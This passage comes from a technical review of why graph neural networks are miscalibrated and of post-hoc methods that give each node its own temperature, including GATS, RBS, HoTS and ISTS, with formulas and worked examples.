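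Their simulations support the general shape of the law. They generated graphs at eight homophily values from 0.25 to 0.95 and fitted a temperature to each. The fitted temperature fell as homophily rose, with a correlation of −0.85. For large d·h̃, the law reduces to T proportional to 1/h̃, a power of −1, and the fitted power was −1.009 with exact homophily values. It weakened to −0.18 when they added noise to those values. Methods that must estimate homophily from a few labels introduce similar noise, so in practice the dependence on homophily can look far weaker than it is.

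The law explains why some nodes are more underconfident than others, but not why a whole network is underconfident. A trained network can rescale the class-template scores, so without some other constraint, training could pick the multiplier that suits the average node, and the errors at high and low homophily would roughly offset each other. Something must therefore keep the multiplier too low.

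### What keeps the logits small

Weight decay is a likely cause of underconfidence. It adds a penalty to the training loss, λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent then multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ before applying the correction from the labels. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (Huang, Xu et al., 2025) proves that in the last layer this shrinkage has the same effect on the updated probabilities as a temperature of 1/(1 − ηλ). This temperature is always above 1, so weight decay lowers confidence a little at each update.

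With the learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0005 that Tae and colleagues used for Cora, a single update gives a temperature of only 1.000005, which compounds to 1.001 over 200 updates. (These figures apply to plain gradient descent. Tae and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient and the decay term together and can have a larger effect.) Weight decay therefore matters less through these small repeated changes than through its balance with the labels at the end of training.

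A further result from Huang and colleagues describes that balance. At the optimum, the last layer's weight vector for class i equals

w_i = (1/λ) × (Σ over training nodes of class i of (1 − p_i)·h − Σ over the other training nodes of p_i·h)

where h here is the node's vector in the last layer and p_i is the probability that the network gives the node for class i. If the network were certain of all its training labels, every 1 − p_i in the first sum and every p_i in the second would be zero, and so would the weights. A network with zero weights is not certain of anything. So with weight decay the network must keep some doubt even about the nodes whose labels it has seen, and the larger λ is, the more doubt it needs to sustain weights of a given size.

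The formula also suggests why few labels might produce low confidence, though Huang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Its sums run over training nodes, so with 20 labels per class they have few terms. To produce the same weights, each term must be larger, which means lower confidence on each node. This applies when the loss is summed over the labelled nodes. If the code averages the loss, the effect disappears.

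Huang and colleagues also proved that, if the last layer's node vectors are held fixed, lowering λ never brings the classes' weight vectors closer together on average. Larger distances between these weight vectors allow larger differences between logits, and hence higher confidence.

The proofs apply to the last layer of any softmax classifier, including the image networks that Guo and colleagues found overconfident. The proofs show that weight decay lowers confidence, but not that it lowers confidence below accuracy. Underconfidence also requires accuracy to be high relative to the logits, which evidence from neighbours could explain. This combined explanation is plausible and fits the CSBM calculation, but Huang and colleagues did not prove it for a GCN on a real graph.

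### Controlled tests

The best evidence on this point comes from the few experiments that change one training setting at a time. Huang and colleagues varied weight decay on Cora, once in the whole GNN and once only in its last layer. Changing it only in the last layer improved calibration more than changing it everywhere, which also lowered accuracy. Averaged over GCNs and GATs on four citation networks, lowering the last layer's weight decay gave an ECE 24% below that of temperature scaling, even though temperature scaling is fitted on held-out labels. Much of the underconfidence therefore responds to this one setting.

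Liu and colleagues varied the length of training. With the settings from the original publications, all five of their architectures were underconfident on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. They then trained a four-layer GCN on Cora without early stopping, the usual practice of ending training once the loss on held-out nodes stops improving, and with a weight decay of 0.0005:

- Around epoch 150, the accuracy and the test loss had levelled off, but the network was still underconfident and the ECE was still falling.
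- Between epochs 200 and 300, the ECE reached its minimum as the network passed from underconfidence to overconfidence.
- After epoch 300, overconfidence kept growing, and by epoch 400 the ECE was 7.8%. Accuracy had barely changed.

The GCN was underconfident when its accuracy and loss levelled off and overconfident after 400 epochs. The architecture, graph and labels stayed the same throughout, so they don't determine the direction of the error by themselves. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.00075, the ECE stayed near its best value instead of rising again. This is one network on one graph, but it fits the account in which fitting the labels pushes the logits up during training and weight decay limits how high they go.

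Early stopping cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also tested simple graph convolution (SGC), which averages features over neighbourhoods and then applies a single linear classifier. It is the trained network closest to the CSBM calculation. They trained it for 100 epochs without early stopping and chose its weight decay by an automatic search. On CiteSeer it classified 72.5% of nodes correctly, with an ECE of 53.6%. If it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 19%, barely above the 16.7% minimum possible with six classes, so it gave the classes almost equal probabilities. Weight decay is the likely reason, but Liu and colleagues did not vary it separately for this model.

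Network width also affects calibration. Liu and colleagues trained GCNs and GATs with between 8 and 1,024 hidden units. As width increased, accuracy stayed nearly constant, while ECE fell at first and then levelled off or rose slightly. Guo and colleagues had linked greater capacity to overconfidence in image networks, and the same tendency would make an underconfident network better calibrated.

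Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the least tested of the suspected causes. Liu and colleagues removed it from all their width experiments, so those results do not show its effect. Tae and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 for every graph.

The evidence that confidence rises with the number of labels per class comes mainly from Wang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues' uncorrected ECEs for 20, 40 and 60 labels per class match Wang's to the last digit, so they are not a second measurement. Neither team held the number of epochs or the weight decay constant relative to the number of labels, and the formula above suggests these could interact.

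### Depth and over-smoothing

In 2022, Min Wang, Hao Yang and Qing Cheng attributed the underconfidence of GNNs to their shallow architectures. On this view, a two-layer network collects too little information to make confident predictions.

Missing information lowers accuracy as well as confidence, so it does not explain underconfidence by itself. In the CSBM example above, a classifier is right about nodes with no neighbours 84% of the time. If it is calibrated, its average confidence on them is also 84%, which is lower than it would be with four helpful neighbours. An underconfident network uses the information it has well enough to be right more often than its confidence implies.

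Two years later, the same three researchers and Jincai Huang proposed a broader account. Wang and colleagues argue that shallow networks with few labels collect too little information from neighbouring nodes and become underconfident, while deep networks with many labels collect too much and become overconfident. They give a proposition and a proof for each half of the argument, but in both proofs they assert the key step without proving it.

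For shallow networks, the proof relies on the claim that class probabilities are close to 1/K because a node's vector contains mainly local information. This claim assumes low confidence instead of deriving it, and the proof does not compare confidence with accuracy.

Over-smoothing, the tendency of repeated averaging to make all node vectors alike, is at least as likely to spread probability across classes as to concentrate it on particular ones. The proof for deep networks relies on the claim that the softmax tends to concentrate it, so that confidence exceeds accuracy. But if all nodes have the same vector, they all get the same probabilities, and the loss is lowest when these match the class frequencies in the training labels. Cora has 20 training labels for each of seven classes, so confidence would be about 14%, the lowest possible.

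Liu and colleagues tested GCNs and GATs with one to ten layers. ECE fell from two layers to three, rose up to five or six, and then fell again as accuracy collapsed. This pattern does not fit a simple rise from underconfidence to overconfidence. They suggest that the deepest networks learned only the class frequencies. All predictions then land in one confidence bin, and ECE is low if the test nodes have similar class frequencies.

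GCNII, an architecture built for many layers, is another awkward case. Huang and colleagues report an ECE of 35.5% for it on Cora, against 9.9% for GraphSAGE, a more conventional network. Overconfidence alone cannot push ECE above the error rate, so GCNII was underconfident on many nodes unless it misclassified more than 35% of them, and a standard two-layer GCN misclassifies about 19%.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues analyse depth more carefully, although they study uncertainty in general and not calibration. They track how much information a node's vector holds about its class from one layer to the next. Layers in an ordinary network can only lose this information, but each GNN layer also brings in nodes one edge further away, so it can both lose and gain information. They prove that on homophilic graphs, where neighbours resemble the node, the gain shrinks with every layer. On heterophilic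 graphs, where neighbours differ from the node, deeper layers can add new information.

This suggests a more plausible version of the depth explanation for Cora and similar graphs. Each extra layer adds less evidence than the one before, but it also adds a weight matrix that the network can use to increase its logits. Past some depth, confidence could grow faster than accuracy. None of these researchers separated the two effects, for instance by adding averaging layers without weights. But Liu and colleagues' four-layer GCN was underconfident at epoch 100 and overconfident at epoch 400, so depth alone does not determine whether a network is underconfident or overconfident.

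### When the graph changes after training

A network can also become overconfident without further training if it makes predictions on a graph that differs from the one it was trained on. Bahi calculated the resulting gap between its confidence and accuracy, again using the CSBM, with two classes and a linear classifier on averaged neighbour features. Bahi calls the training graph the source and the new one the target.

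For nodes of one class, the logit is Gaussian with mean m and variance s². For the other class it has mean −m and the same variance. Bayes' rule then gives the true log-odds at a logit of t as 2mt/s². With κ = 2m/s² and t > 0,

confidence = σ(t), accuracy = σ(κt)

where σ(·) is the sigmoid function and not the noise level. The number κ is the calibration slope, with an intercept of zero, so the model is underconfident when κ is above 1 and the best temperature is 1/κ. Suppose the model states a confidence of 90%. Its odds are 9 to 1. At κ = 0.5, the true odds are the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so the model is right 75% of the time. At κ = 1.5, they are 27 to 1, and it is right 96% of the time.

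How κ depends on the graph follows from the same calculation as before. Averaging over neighbours leaves a share 2h − 1 of the class signal. Bahi treats the classes of a node's neighbours as random draws, so they add a variance of 4h(1 − h)ρ₀² to the σ² from the features. If the model was calibrated on a source graph with homophily h_s, its slope on a target graph with homophily h_t is

κ = (2h_t − 1)(1 + 4h_s(1 − h_s)R) / ((2h_s − 1)(1 + 4h_t(1 − h_t)R))

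where R = ρ₀²/σ² measures how well the features alone separate the classes. The table applies this to a model calibrated at a homophily of 0.8, with R = 1.

| Target homophily | κ | Best temperature | Accuracy when the model states 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 1.68 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 3.59 | 65% |

If homophily rises after training, neighbours become stronger evidence but the logits stay the same, so the model is underconfident; if homophily falls, it is overconfident. At a homophily of 0.5, the slope is zero and accuracy is 50% at every confidence level. Below 0.5, the model is wrong more often than right.

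The number of neighbours cancels out of the formula because Bahi compares graphs with the same average degree. Before that comparison, the slope in the expression for κ is proportional to the degree. By the same reasoning, if a graph became denser at the same homophily, an unchanged model would become underconfident.

Noisier features act in one direction only. If the variance of the feature noise grows by a factor of 1 + γ at the same homophily, the slope becomes

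κ = (1 + 4h(1 − h)R) / (1 + 4h(1 − h)R + γ)

which is always below 1. At a homophily of 0.8 with R = 1, doubling the noise variance (γ = 1) gives κ = 0.62, and a stated 90% is right 80% of the time.

The theory assumes that the model is calibrated on the source graph and describes how a shift changes that calibration, so it cannot explain why a GCN trained on Cora is underconfident there. It does extend to models that start out miscalibrated, because the classifier's overall scale cancels in the ratio of the slope after the shift to the slope before it. If homophily fell from 0.8 to 0.7, a model with a slope of 1.5 on its own graph would have a slope of 1.5 × 0.59 = 0.89, going from underconfidence to mild overconfidence with no change in its weights.

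Bahi's assumptions differ from those of Tae and colleagues mainly in how they treat homophily. Tae and colleagues fix each node's local homophily and find a different temperature for each value. Bahi instead uses one homophily for the whole graph and counts the variation between neighbourhoods as noise, so all nodes have the same κ and a single temperature is optimal.

### Simulations, real graphs and missing labels

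Bahi took a model calibrated on simulated two-class graphs with a homophily of 0.8 and tested it on target graphs with homophily between 0.55 and 0.9. The measured slope followed the formula closely. ECE rose from 0.4% at the source to as much as 25%, and the predicted temperature brought it back to 2% or less. Over a larger grid of homophily and noise values, the predicted temperatures had a correlation of 0.99 with the best temperatures and an average error of 0.11. The formula is exact only for very large numbers of neighbours, but Bahi found it accurate at about 20 per node.

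Bahi then added noise to the features of five real graphs, trained logistic regressions on them, and compared four ways of handling the models' miscalibration. The figures are ECEs in per cent.

| Graph | Homophily | No correction | Temperature fitted before the shift | STAC, without target labels | Temperature fitted with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire | 0.05 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
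| Amazon Ratings | 0.38 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 43.2 | 2.4 |
| Tolokers | 0.59 | 13.2 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| Minesweeper | 0.68 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| Questions | 0.84 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

A single temperature fitted to labels from the target graph brought the ECE to 2.4% or less on every graph, including Roman Empire, which has 18 classes. Bahi also rewired up to 75% of the edges. This doubled the ECE on Minesweeper from 7% to 14%, but a single temperature again brought the ECE to 3% or less on all five graphs. Most of the error after a uniform shift was therefore an error of scale, as the theorem predicts, even though these graphs are very different from the CSBM. These results are a weaker test of the formula for κ, because Bahi fitted the temperatures to labels instead of computing them from homophily and noise.

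On Roman Empire, the model was underconfident at first and became overconfident as the noise grew. A temperature fitted before the shift raises confidence to correct the initial underconfidence. Raising the confidence of an overconfident model makes its calibration worse, which probably explains why temperature scaling increased the ECE from 14.5% to 20.6%.

In practice, labels for the target graph are often missing. Bahi therefore proposed STAC (Structure-aware Test-time Adaptive Calibration), which leaves the model unchanged and tries to find the temperature without those labels. It makes two estimates of the model's accuracy on the target graph. One is the share of nodes whose confidence exceeds a threshold carried over from the source graph. The other is how often the model's predictions agree across several runs, each with small random changes to the features and edges. STAC then chooses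 the temperature at which average confidence equals the lower estimate.

In a simulation with a trained two-layer GCN and noisier features, the true accuracy was 61%. STAC cut the ECE from 20.3% to 10.0%, compared with 19.1% for a temperature fitted before the shift and 2.4% for one fitted with target labels. STAC raised the ECE on all five real graphs, slightly on Minesweeper and Questions and severely on Amazon Ratings, where it estimated an accuracy of 81% but the true figure was 38%. Because STAC sets average confidence to its estimate, this 43-point error led to an ECE of 43.2%.

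The weak part is the estimate of accuracy. Bahi points out that researchers developed both estimators mainly for images and text, where examples are independent. On a graph, a node's prediction also depends on how much its neighbours have changed, and homophily can shift too. Agreement between runs is also a doubtful guide because it measures how stable a prediction is, and a model that averages over many neighbours can give the same wrong answer every time.

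## Post-hoc methods that give each node its own temperature

A post-hoc calibration method corrects a network's probabilities after training without changing the network. Temperature scaling is the simplest such method, but it gives every node the same temperature, and in the CSBM calculation nodes with many neighbours of their own class need lower temperatures than nodes with few. Since 2021, researchers have proposed at least nine methods that vary the temperature across the graph. A node's true class is unknown at prediction time, so each method replaces the share of same-class neighbours with quantities computed from the network's output and the graph.

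### The shared recipe

With small variations, the methods follow four steps:

1. Train the GNN as usual, freeze it, and record the logits z_i of every node.
2. Compute a positive temperature T_i for each node from the logits and the graph, using a formula or a small network with adjustable parameters.
3. Divide all of the node's logits by T_i and apply the softmax.
4. Choose the parameters that minimise the negative log-likelihood, −Σ ln p_i(y_i), over held-out nodes with known labels y_i. This is the cross-entropy under another name.

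As with a single temperature, the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. However, the ranking of nodes by confidence can change, because two nodes with equal confidence can receive different temperatures. Someone who acts only on the most confident predictions could then choose different nodes.

Hsu and colleagues train the GNN on 10% of the nodes and fit the calibrator on another 5%, which is only 134 nodes on Cora. Like Tae and colleagues, they use the loss on the GNN's training nodes to decide when to stop fitting the calibrator. This is an awkward choice because the GNN has already fitted those labels and is probably more accurate on them than on other nodes.

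A node's temperature T_i cannot be fitted from that node's label alone. If the prediction is right, the loss keeps falling as T_i approaches zero. If it is wrong, the loss is lowest at a high, often infinite, temperature. Every method must therefore pool nodes and assume that similar nodes need similar temperatures, and the methods differ mainly in how they define similarity.

Tae and colleagues prove that the simplest rule, which pools nodes with similar logits and ignores the graph, is suboptimal whenever nodes with identical logits need different temperatures. In the earlier CSBM example, two nodes with the same class scores should have confidences of 0.93 and 0.65 because their homophily differs. If such nodes are equally common, a rule that uses only the scores can do no better than give both 0.79, which raises the average negative log-likelihood by about 0.06. The shared confidence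 is still calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 79% of these predictions are correct. Node-wise temperatures can therefore improve the likelihood and the ranking of nodes even where ECE does not change.

The theorem does not guarantee that an estimate of homophily will help. A GNN's logits already depend on the neighbours' features, so the estimate can help only if it adds information that the logits lack.

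### CaGCN

CaGCN, from the 2021 paper that reported the underconfidence of GNNs, uses a second GCN as the calibrator:

T_i = GCN(Z, A)_i

where Z holds the logits of all nodes and A the edges, and the output is always positive. Seo, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Prediction Uncertainty in GNNs*, summarise the reasoning behind it. A node whose neighbours disagree with it is hard to classify, so its confidence should stay the same or fall. A node whose neighbours agree with it should become more confident, which also counters the general underconfidence. Message passing in the second GCN lets each temperature depend on the neighbours' logits.

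Hsu and colleagues used two layers and 16 hidden units for this second GCN. Huang (2026), in *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation*, counts 145 parameters for it on Cora (this is not the Huang whose team studied weight decay). Each hidden unit takes seven logits and a constant as input, and the output takes the 16 hidden units and a constant, which gives 8 × 16 + 17 parameters. By the same arithmetic, the network needs 1,153 parameters on CoraFull, which has 70 classes.

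CaGCN's main weakness is that it needs many labels. On CoraFull, Hsu and colleagues found that it needed more than 5% of the nodes, or about 1,000 labels, to reach an acceptable ECE. They suspect that the architecture is too complex for the task. They also note that a GCN weights neighbours in a fixed way, so it cannot give more weight to the neighbours that matter most for calibration. The CaGCN paper proposed fitting the model with a margin-based loss, but this did not help in Hsu and colleagues' experiments.

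### Ratio-binned scaling

Liu and colleagues take the opposite approach and fit as few numbers as possible. Their ratio-binned scaling (RBS) estimates the share of a node's neighbours that have its class as

r_i = (1/|N(i)|) × Σ_j p_j(ŷ_i)

where N(i) is the set of neighbours, ŷ_i is the class that the GNN predicts for node i, and p_j(ŷ_i) is the probability that the GNN gives to this class at neighbour j. If four neighbours give the predicted class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.65. RBS then divides the range from 0 to 1 into two, three or four equal bins and fits one temperature for the nodes in each bin. With two bins, this node would share its temperature with every node whose estimate is above 0.5.

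The estimate inherits the errors of the network it is meant to correct. If all four neighbours belong to the predicted class but an underconfident GNN gives that class a probability of only 0.5 at each, the estimate is 0.5 instead of 1, and the node is assigned to the lower of two bins. If the GNN predicts the wrong class for the node itself, the estimate measures agreement with that class.

Liu and colleagues also ran RBS with the true ratios, and calibration improved in nearly every experiment. This comparison overstates what a better estimate could achieve, because the true ratio, like local homophily, depends on the node's own label.

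Equal-width bins can also leave very few labels for fitting some of the temperatures. In one of Huang's settings, a GAT on the Photo graph, the negative log-likelihood had a standard deviation of 0.183 across 15 runs after RBS, compared with 0.011 after ordinary temperature scaling. The likely cause is a bin with too few labels.

### GATS: the formula

Hsu and colleagues built graph attention temperature scaling (GATS) around the five factors they had connected with miscalibration. It computes

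T_i = (1/H) × Σ_h softplus( ω·δ_i + Σ_j α_ij γ_j τ_j^h ) + T_0

The inner sum runs over the node itself and its neighbours. The function softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x) turns any number into a positive one. The outer sum averages over H attention heads, which are copies of the calculation with different weights; Hsu and colleagues use eight.

| Term | Meaning | Factor it represents | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
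| T_0 | an offset shared by all nodes | general underconfidence | 1 |
| τ_j^h | a contribution computed from node j's logits | spread of predictive entropy | one per class and head |
| δ_i | the node's confidence minus its neighbours' average, multiplied by ω | relative confidence | 1 (ω) |
| α_ij | the attention weight of node j | agreement with neighbours | none of its own |
| γ_j | a scaling factor: γ_t for training nodes, γ_n for their direct neighbours, 1 for all others | distance to training nodes | 2 (γ_t and γ_n) |

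With K classes, GATS has K × H + 4 parameters. That is 60 on Cora and 564 on CoraFull.

Two terms need a formula of their own. To obtain τ_j^h, GATS rescales the logits of node j to the range from 0 to 1, sorts them by size, and takes the inner product of the result with a learned vector θ^h. The sorting removes the identity of the classes, so only the shape of the distribution counts. The attention weights come from the similarity between the logits of two nodes:

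α_ij = softmax over j of LeakyReLU( z_i · z_j / (γ_i γ_j) )

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones. Neighbours with similar logits receive more weight. Each node's weights add up to 1.

### GATS: one node's temperature

In this example, a graph has three classes, and node A has two neighbours, B and C. B is a training node, so A is a direct neighbour of one. C is neither a training node nor a direct neighbour of one. To keep the example short, we use one head and assume the fitted parameters are T_0 = 0.4, ω = 1, γ_t = 1.5, γ_n = 1.2 and θ = (−1, 0.8, 0).

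| Node | Logits | Confidence | γ | Rescaled and sorted | τ | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | −0.6 | 0.391 |
| B | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 1.5 | 1, 0, 0 | −1.0 | 0.425 |
| C | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.51 | 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | −0.6 | 0.185 |

1. The neighbours' average confidence is 0.65, so the relative confidence of A is 0.54 − 0.65 = −0.11.
2. The similarity of A with itself is 1.8/(1.2 × 1.2) = 1.25. With B it is 2.4/(1.2 × 1.5) = 1.33, and with C it is 0.6/(1.2 × 1) = 0.5. The softmax of these three numbers gives the attention weights in the table.
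3. The weighted sum of the contributions is 0.391 × 1.2 × (−0.6) + 0.425 × 1.5 × (−1) + 0.185 × 1 × (−0.6) = −1.03.
4. The temperature is ln(1 + e^(−0.11 − 1.03)) + 0.4 = 0.28 + 0.4 = 0.68.

Dividing A's logits by 0.68 raises its confidence from 0.54 to 0.63. If B were not a training node, every γ would be 1, A's temperature would be 0.73 and its confidence would be 0.61. When ω is positive, a node that is less confident than its neighbours gets a lower temperature and so becomes more confident. This fits the observation that such nodes have larger calibration errors in networks that are mostly underconfident.

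### GATS: what its terms contribute

Hsu and colleagues start the fitting from T_0 = γ_t = γ_n = 1 and ω = 0. They also test the method on Cora, CiteSeer and Photo with one component removed at a time. Removing the relative confidence raised ECE by at most 0.07 percentage points in six settings, far less than the variation between runs. Removing the entire attention sum, which leaves only ω and T_0, barely changed ECE for the GCN on Cora (3.64% with the sum and 3.63% without it) but raised it from 3.86% to 4.81% for the GAT on CiteSeer.

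Sorting the logits mattered more, since ECE was higher in all six settings when the attention term received unsorted logits than when the term was removed. Unsorted logits allow a separate rule for each class, but 134 labels over seven classes are too few to learn these rules. CaGCN takes the logits class by class, so it probably has the same problem.

The formula also does not always reflect whether a node's neighbours agree with its prediction. Suppose that a node and all its neighbours have logits of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 in some order, and that none of them is near a training node. Sorting gives every node the same τ, the relative confidence is zero, and the attention weights add up to 1. The temperature is then the same whether all the neighbours predict the node's class or all predict a different one. Agreement affects the GATS temperature only by shifting attention weight between nodes whose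 distributions have different shapes.

GATS needs the logits of all neighbours, which takes a lot of memory on large graphs. Tae and colleagues could not run it within 24 GB of graphics memory on Reddit, a graph with 233,000 nodes and 115 million edges. Hsu and colleagues limit their conclusions to homophilic graphs because they studied the five factors only on such graphs.

### SimCalib

SimCalib adds two similarity signals. Tang, Wu and colleagues, in *SimCalib*, compute one temperature from each and mix the resulting probabilities:

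p_i = ω × softmax(z_i / T_feat) + (1 − ω) × softmax(z_i / T_move)

Here ω is a number between 0 and 1, set in advance. Both parts of the mixture rank the classes in the same order, so mixing them doesn't change the predicted class.

The first temperature, T_feat, depends on how far a node is from a prototype of each class. Tang and colleagues compute each prototype by averaging the frozen GNN's first-layer vectors over the labelled nodes of that class. They then measure the node's Mahalanobis distance to each prototype, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the features. A small GNN takes these K distances and the edges as input and outputs a temperature. Its input size depends on the number of classes, not the width of the first layer, which keeps the number of parameters down.

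Like GATS, the second temperature, T_move, uses attention over neighbours with sorted logits. But it replaces the learned γ with the actual distance to the nearest training node and multiplies each message by a power of (d_i + 1)/(d_j + 1), where d_i is the number of neighbours of node i. The ratio comes from earlier work on over-smoothing, in which a node's vector tends to move away from the other class only if both its homophily and its relative degree are high.

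Tang and colleagues motivate the design with a theorem that, in a two-class Gaussian model, estimating one node's class mean from the data of two related nodes lowers the ECE with high probability. The theorem assumes that a linear formula with known constants relates the two nodes' class means. It supports the general idea of pooling similar nodes, but they do not derive either temperature from it.

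SimCalib needs more inputs than GATS: hidden vectors, logits, degrees, distances and the labels behind the prototypes. The Mahalanobis distance also requires an estimate of the features' covariance matrix. For a first layer with 64 units, the width Hsu and colleagues used in their experiments, this matrix has 2,080 distinct entries, while 15% of Cora is only about 400 labelled nodes. The published formula for T_move divides by the distance to the nearest training node, which is zero for the training nodes themselves, so an implementation needs some adjustment there.

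### Simi-Mailbox

On CoraFull, Seo and colleagues found both underconfident and overconfident groups of nodes at nearly every level of agreement between nodes and their neighbours. They sorted the nodes into a ten-by-ten grid by confidence and by the share of neighbours with the same predicted class, then computed the gap between accuracy and confidence in each cell. They therefore question the assumption that nodes with the same level of agreement have similar calibration errors. A method that pools nodes only by agreement averages over the opposite errors within each level.

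Seo and colleagues found that CaGCN and GATS left such errors behind. Among nodes to which CaGCN gave a confidence above 0.9 although only 10% to 20% of their neighbours agreed with them, the gap between confidence and accuracy reached 16 percentage points. These nodes must have been overconfident, although Seo and colleagues call them underconfident. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a group with a confidence above 0.9 can be underconfident by at most 10 points. Overconfidence is also what one would expect where most neighbours disagree.

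Simi-Mailbox groups nodes by confidence and by how similar their representations are to those of their neighbours, then fits one temperature per group. Nodes in a group need not be connected or close in the graph. The method extends ratio-binned scaling from one grouping variable to two.

Finer groups leave fewer labels for fitting each temperature. With a ten-by-ten grid like the one in the Simi-Mailbox analysis, Cora's 134 calibration nodes would average 1.3 per cell, and CoraFull's 990 would average about ten. Simi-Mailbox needs groups large enough to fit a temperature but small enough that overconfident and underconfident nodes do not share a group.

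### GETS and WATS

GETS (2025) uses a larger calibrator, a mixture of experts in which a gating network combines the outputs of several GNNs with weights that differ from node to node. The experts receive different combinations of the logits, the node's features and its degree. Huang counts about 140,000 parameters on Cora, roughly a thousand per calibration label.

As Tae and colleagues describe it, GETS also departs from the recipe by multiplying the logit of each class c by its own positive factor, softplus(T_i,c), instead of dividing all logits of a node by one number. This can change the predicted class. For example, if the two highest logits are 1.0 and 0.9 and their factors are 1 and 1.2, the scaled logits are 1.0 and 1.08, so the prediction switches. GETS changed the predicted class of at least one test node in 98.6% of 360 experiments by Tae and colleagues. Any improvement after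 GETS can therefore come partly from changed predictions and not only from better calibration.

WATS computes each node's temperature from graph wavelets that describe the node's position. Such a wavelet is like a unit of heat placed on a node and left to spread along the edges. The pattern of heat reflects the node's immediate surroundings at first and a wider region later. WATS does not need the neighbours' logits, and it has 113 parameters on Cora.

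One drawback is that wavelets describe the shape of the graph but not the classes in it. Two nodes in similarly shaped surroundings have similar wavelets even if only one has neighbours of its own class. The clustering coefficient and PageRank, which also ignore classes, had almost no correlation with correctness in the comparison by Tae and colleagues. Wavelets are a richer description than either, but they may also correlate poorly with correctness. WATS is also sensitive to when fitting stops. Huang compared two stopping rules and got better results by training until the calibration loss converged, which is not the rule in the official code.

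### HoTS

HoTS is the only one of these methods whose formula starts from the homophily law. Tae and colleagues begin with two classes and a node whose logits differ by δ. If nodes with its homophily are right with probability q, the calibrated confidence should satisfy σ(δ/T) = q, so

T = δ / ln(q/(1 − q))

A logit gap of 1 in a group that is right 88% of the time needs a temperature of 0.5. The temperature rises with the size of the logits and falls with the reliability of the group. For more than two classes, and with homophily in place of reliability, this becomes

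T_i = T_base + β × √(2K ln K × (1 − e_i)) / (|h̃_i| + 0.02)^α

where e_i is the entropy of the node's prediction divided by its maximum, ln K, and h̃_i is the estimated normalised homophily. The square root stands in for the length of the logit vector. For nearly uniform predictions, the entropy is about ln K − |z|²/(2K) when the logits average zero, and solving for |z| gives this expression. The fitted numbers are T_base, β and α. Without T_base, all nodes with the same homophily would end up with roughly the same confidence.

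Suppose there are seven classes, e_i = 0.5, T_base = 0.3, β = 0.1 and α = 0.7. A node with an estimated homophily of 0.9 gets a temperature of 0.70, and one with 0.4 gets 1.12. When the estimated homophily is 1/7, the level expected by chance, the temperature rises to 6.0. At zero it falls to 1.5, because the formula uses the absolute value of h̃_i.

The absolute value has a stronger effect with two classes, where a node with no neighbours of its own class gets the same temperature as one with only such neighbours. That may suit a network whose weights have learned to use neighbours of the other class as evidence, but on a mostly homophilic graph it sharpens predictions that are probably wrong. Tae and colleagues say they chose the absolute value for stability and it does not follow from the law.

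An auxiliary two-layer GCN estimates homophily by predicting the share of same-class neighbours from the node features and edges. Its training targets use only neighbours with known labels. In the experiments of Tae and colleagues, 30% of nodes have known labels, so a node with four neighbours has 1.2 labelled neighbours on average, and about a quarter of such nodes have none. Many targets are therefore 0 or 1. The auxiliary GCN also uses the calibration labels, so its estimates could be more accurate on the calibration nodes than on test nodes. In that case, the fitted α would give the estimates too much weight.

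HoTS has three temperature parameters and, on Cora, about 46,000 weights in the auxiliary GCN. Those weights seem to contribute little. Averaged over 18 graphs, the ECE was 4.79% with the full formula and 4.83% with a version that uses only the entropy.

### ISTS

The most recent method, from November 2026, drops the auxiliary networks. Interpretable structural temperature scaling (ISTS) is a linear model inside a softplus. Huang sets

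T_i = softplus(b + w · φ_i) + 0.05

where φ_i holds 11 descriptors of the node, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all nodes. With the constant b, this makes 12 parameters, whatever the number of classes or the size of the graph.

| Group | Descriptors |
|---|---|
| Confidence | the node's confidence; its normalised entropy |
| Neighbourhood | share of neighbours with the same predicted class; relative confidence; average similarity between the node's probabilities and its neighbours'; logarithm of one plus the degree |
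| Label propagation | score of the predicted class; highest score of any class |
| Distance | whether the nearest training node is one, two, or at least three edges away |

Label propagation spreads the training labels along the edges for ten rounds, without using any features. If its scores are highest for a different class from the one the GNN predicts, the GNN is more likely to be wrong. The distance descriptors and several others come directly from the five factors of Hsu and colleagues.

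A positive weight raises the temperature of nodes with a high value of that descriptor, and a negative one lowers it. ISTS fits the weights by minimising the average negative log-likelihood plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the method approaches ordinary temperature scaling, with the same temperature for every node. Huang chooses λ by cross-validation within the calibration set, taking the largest candidate between 0.001 and 100 whose loss is within one standard error of the best, so that temperatures differ between nodes only where the labels support it.

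This rule often selected λ = 100, which makes the temperatures nearly constant across nodes. It did so in 114 of 210 runs overall, including 28 of 30 on CiteSeer. On Computers, it allowed real differences between temperatures in 26 of 30 runs, and the largest positive weights were on relative confidence and on being three or more edges from any training label. On Computers and Photo, nodes that far away were still overconfident by 16 to 27 percentage points after ordinary temperature scaling. ISTS raised their temperatures the most and reduced their overconfidence to between 8 and 18 points.

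The weights are harder to interpret than the method's name suggests. Confidence and entropy carry nearly the same information, as do the two label-propagation scores. These pairs have absolute correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, so the fitting can shift weight within a pair without changing the temperatures much. The weight kept the same non-zero sign across all five data splits in only 33 of the 154 combinations of setting and descriptor. Huang therefore recommends interpreting the temperatures rather than the individual weights.

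### Parameters, labels and fitting time

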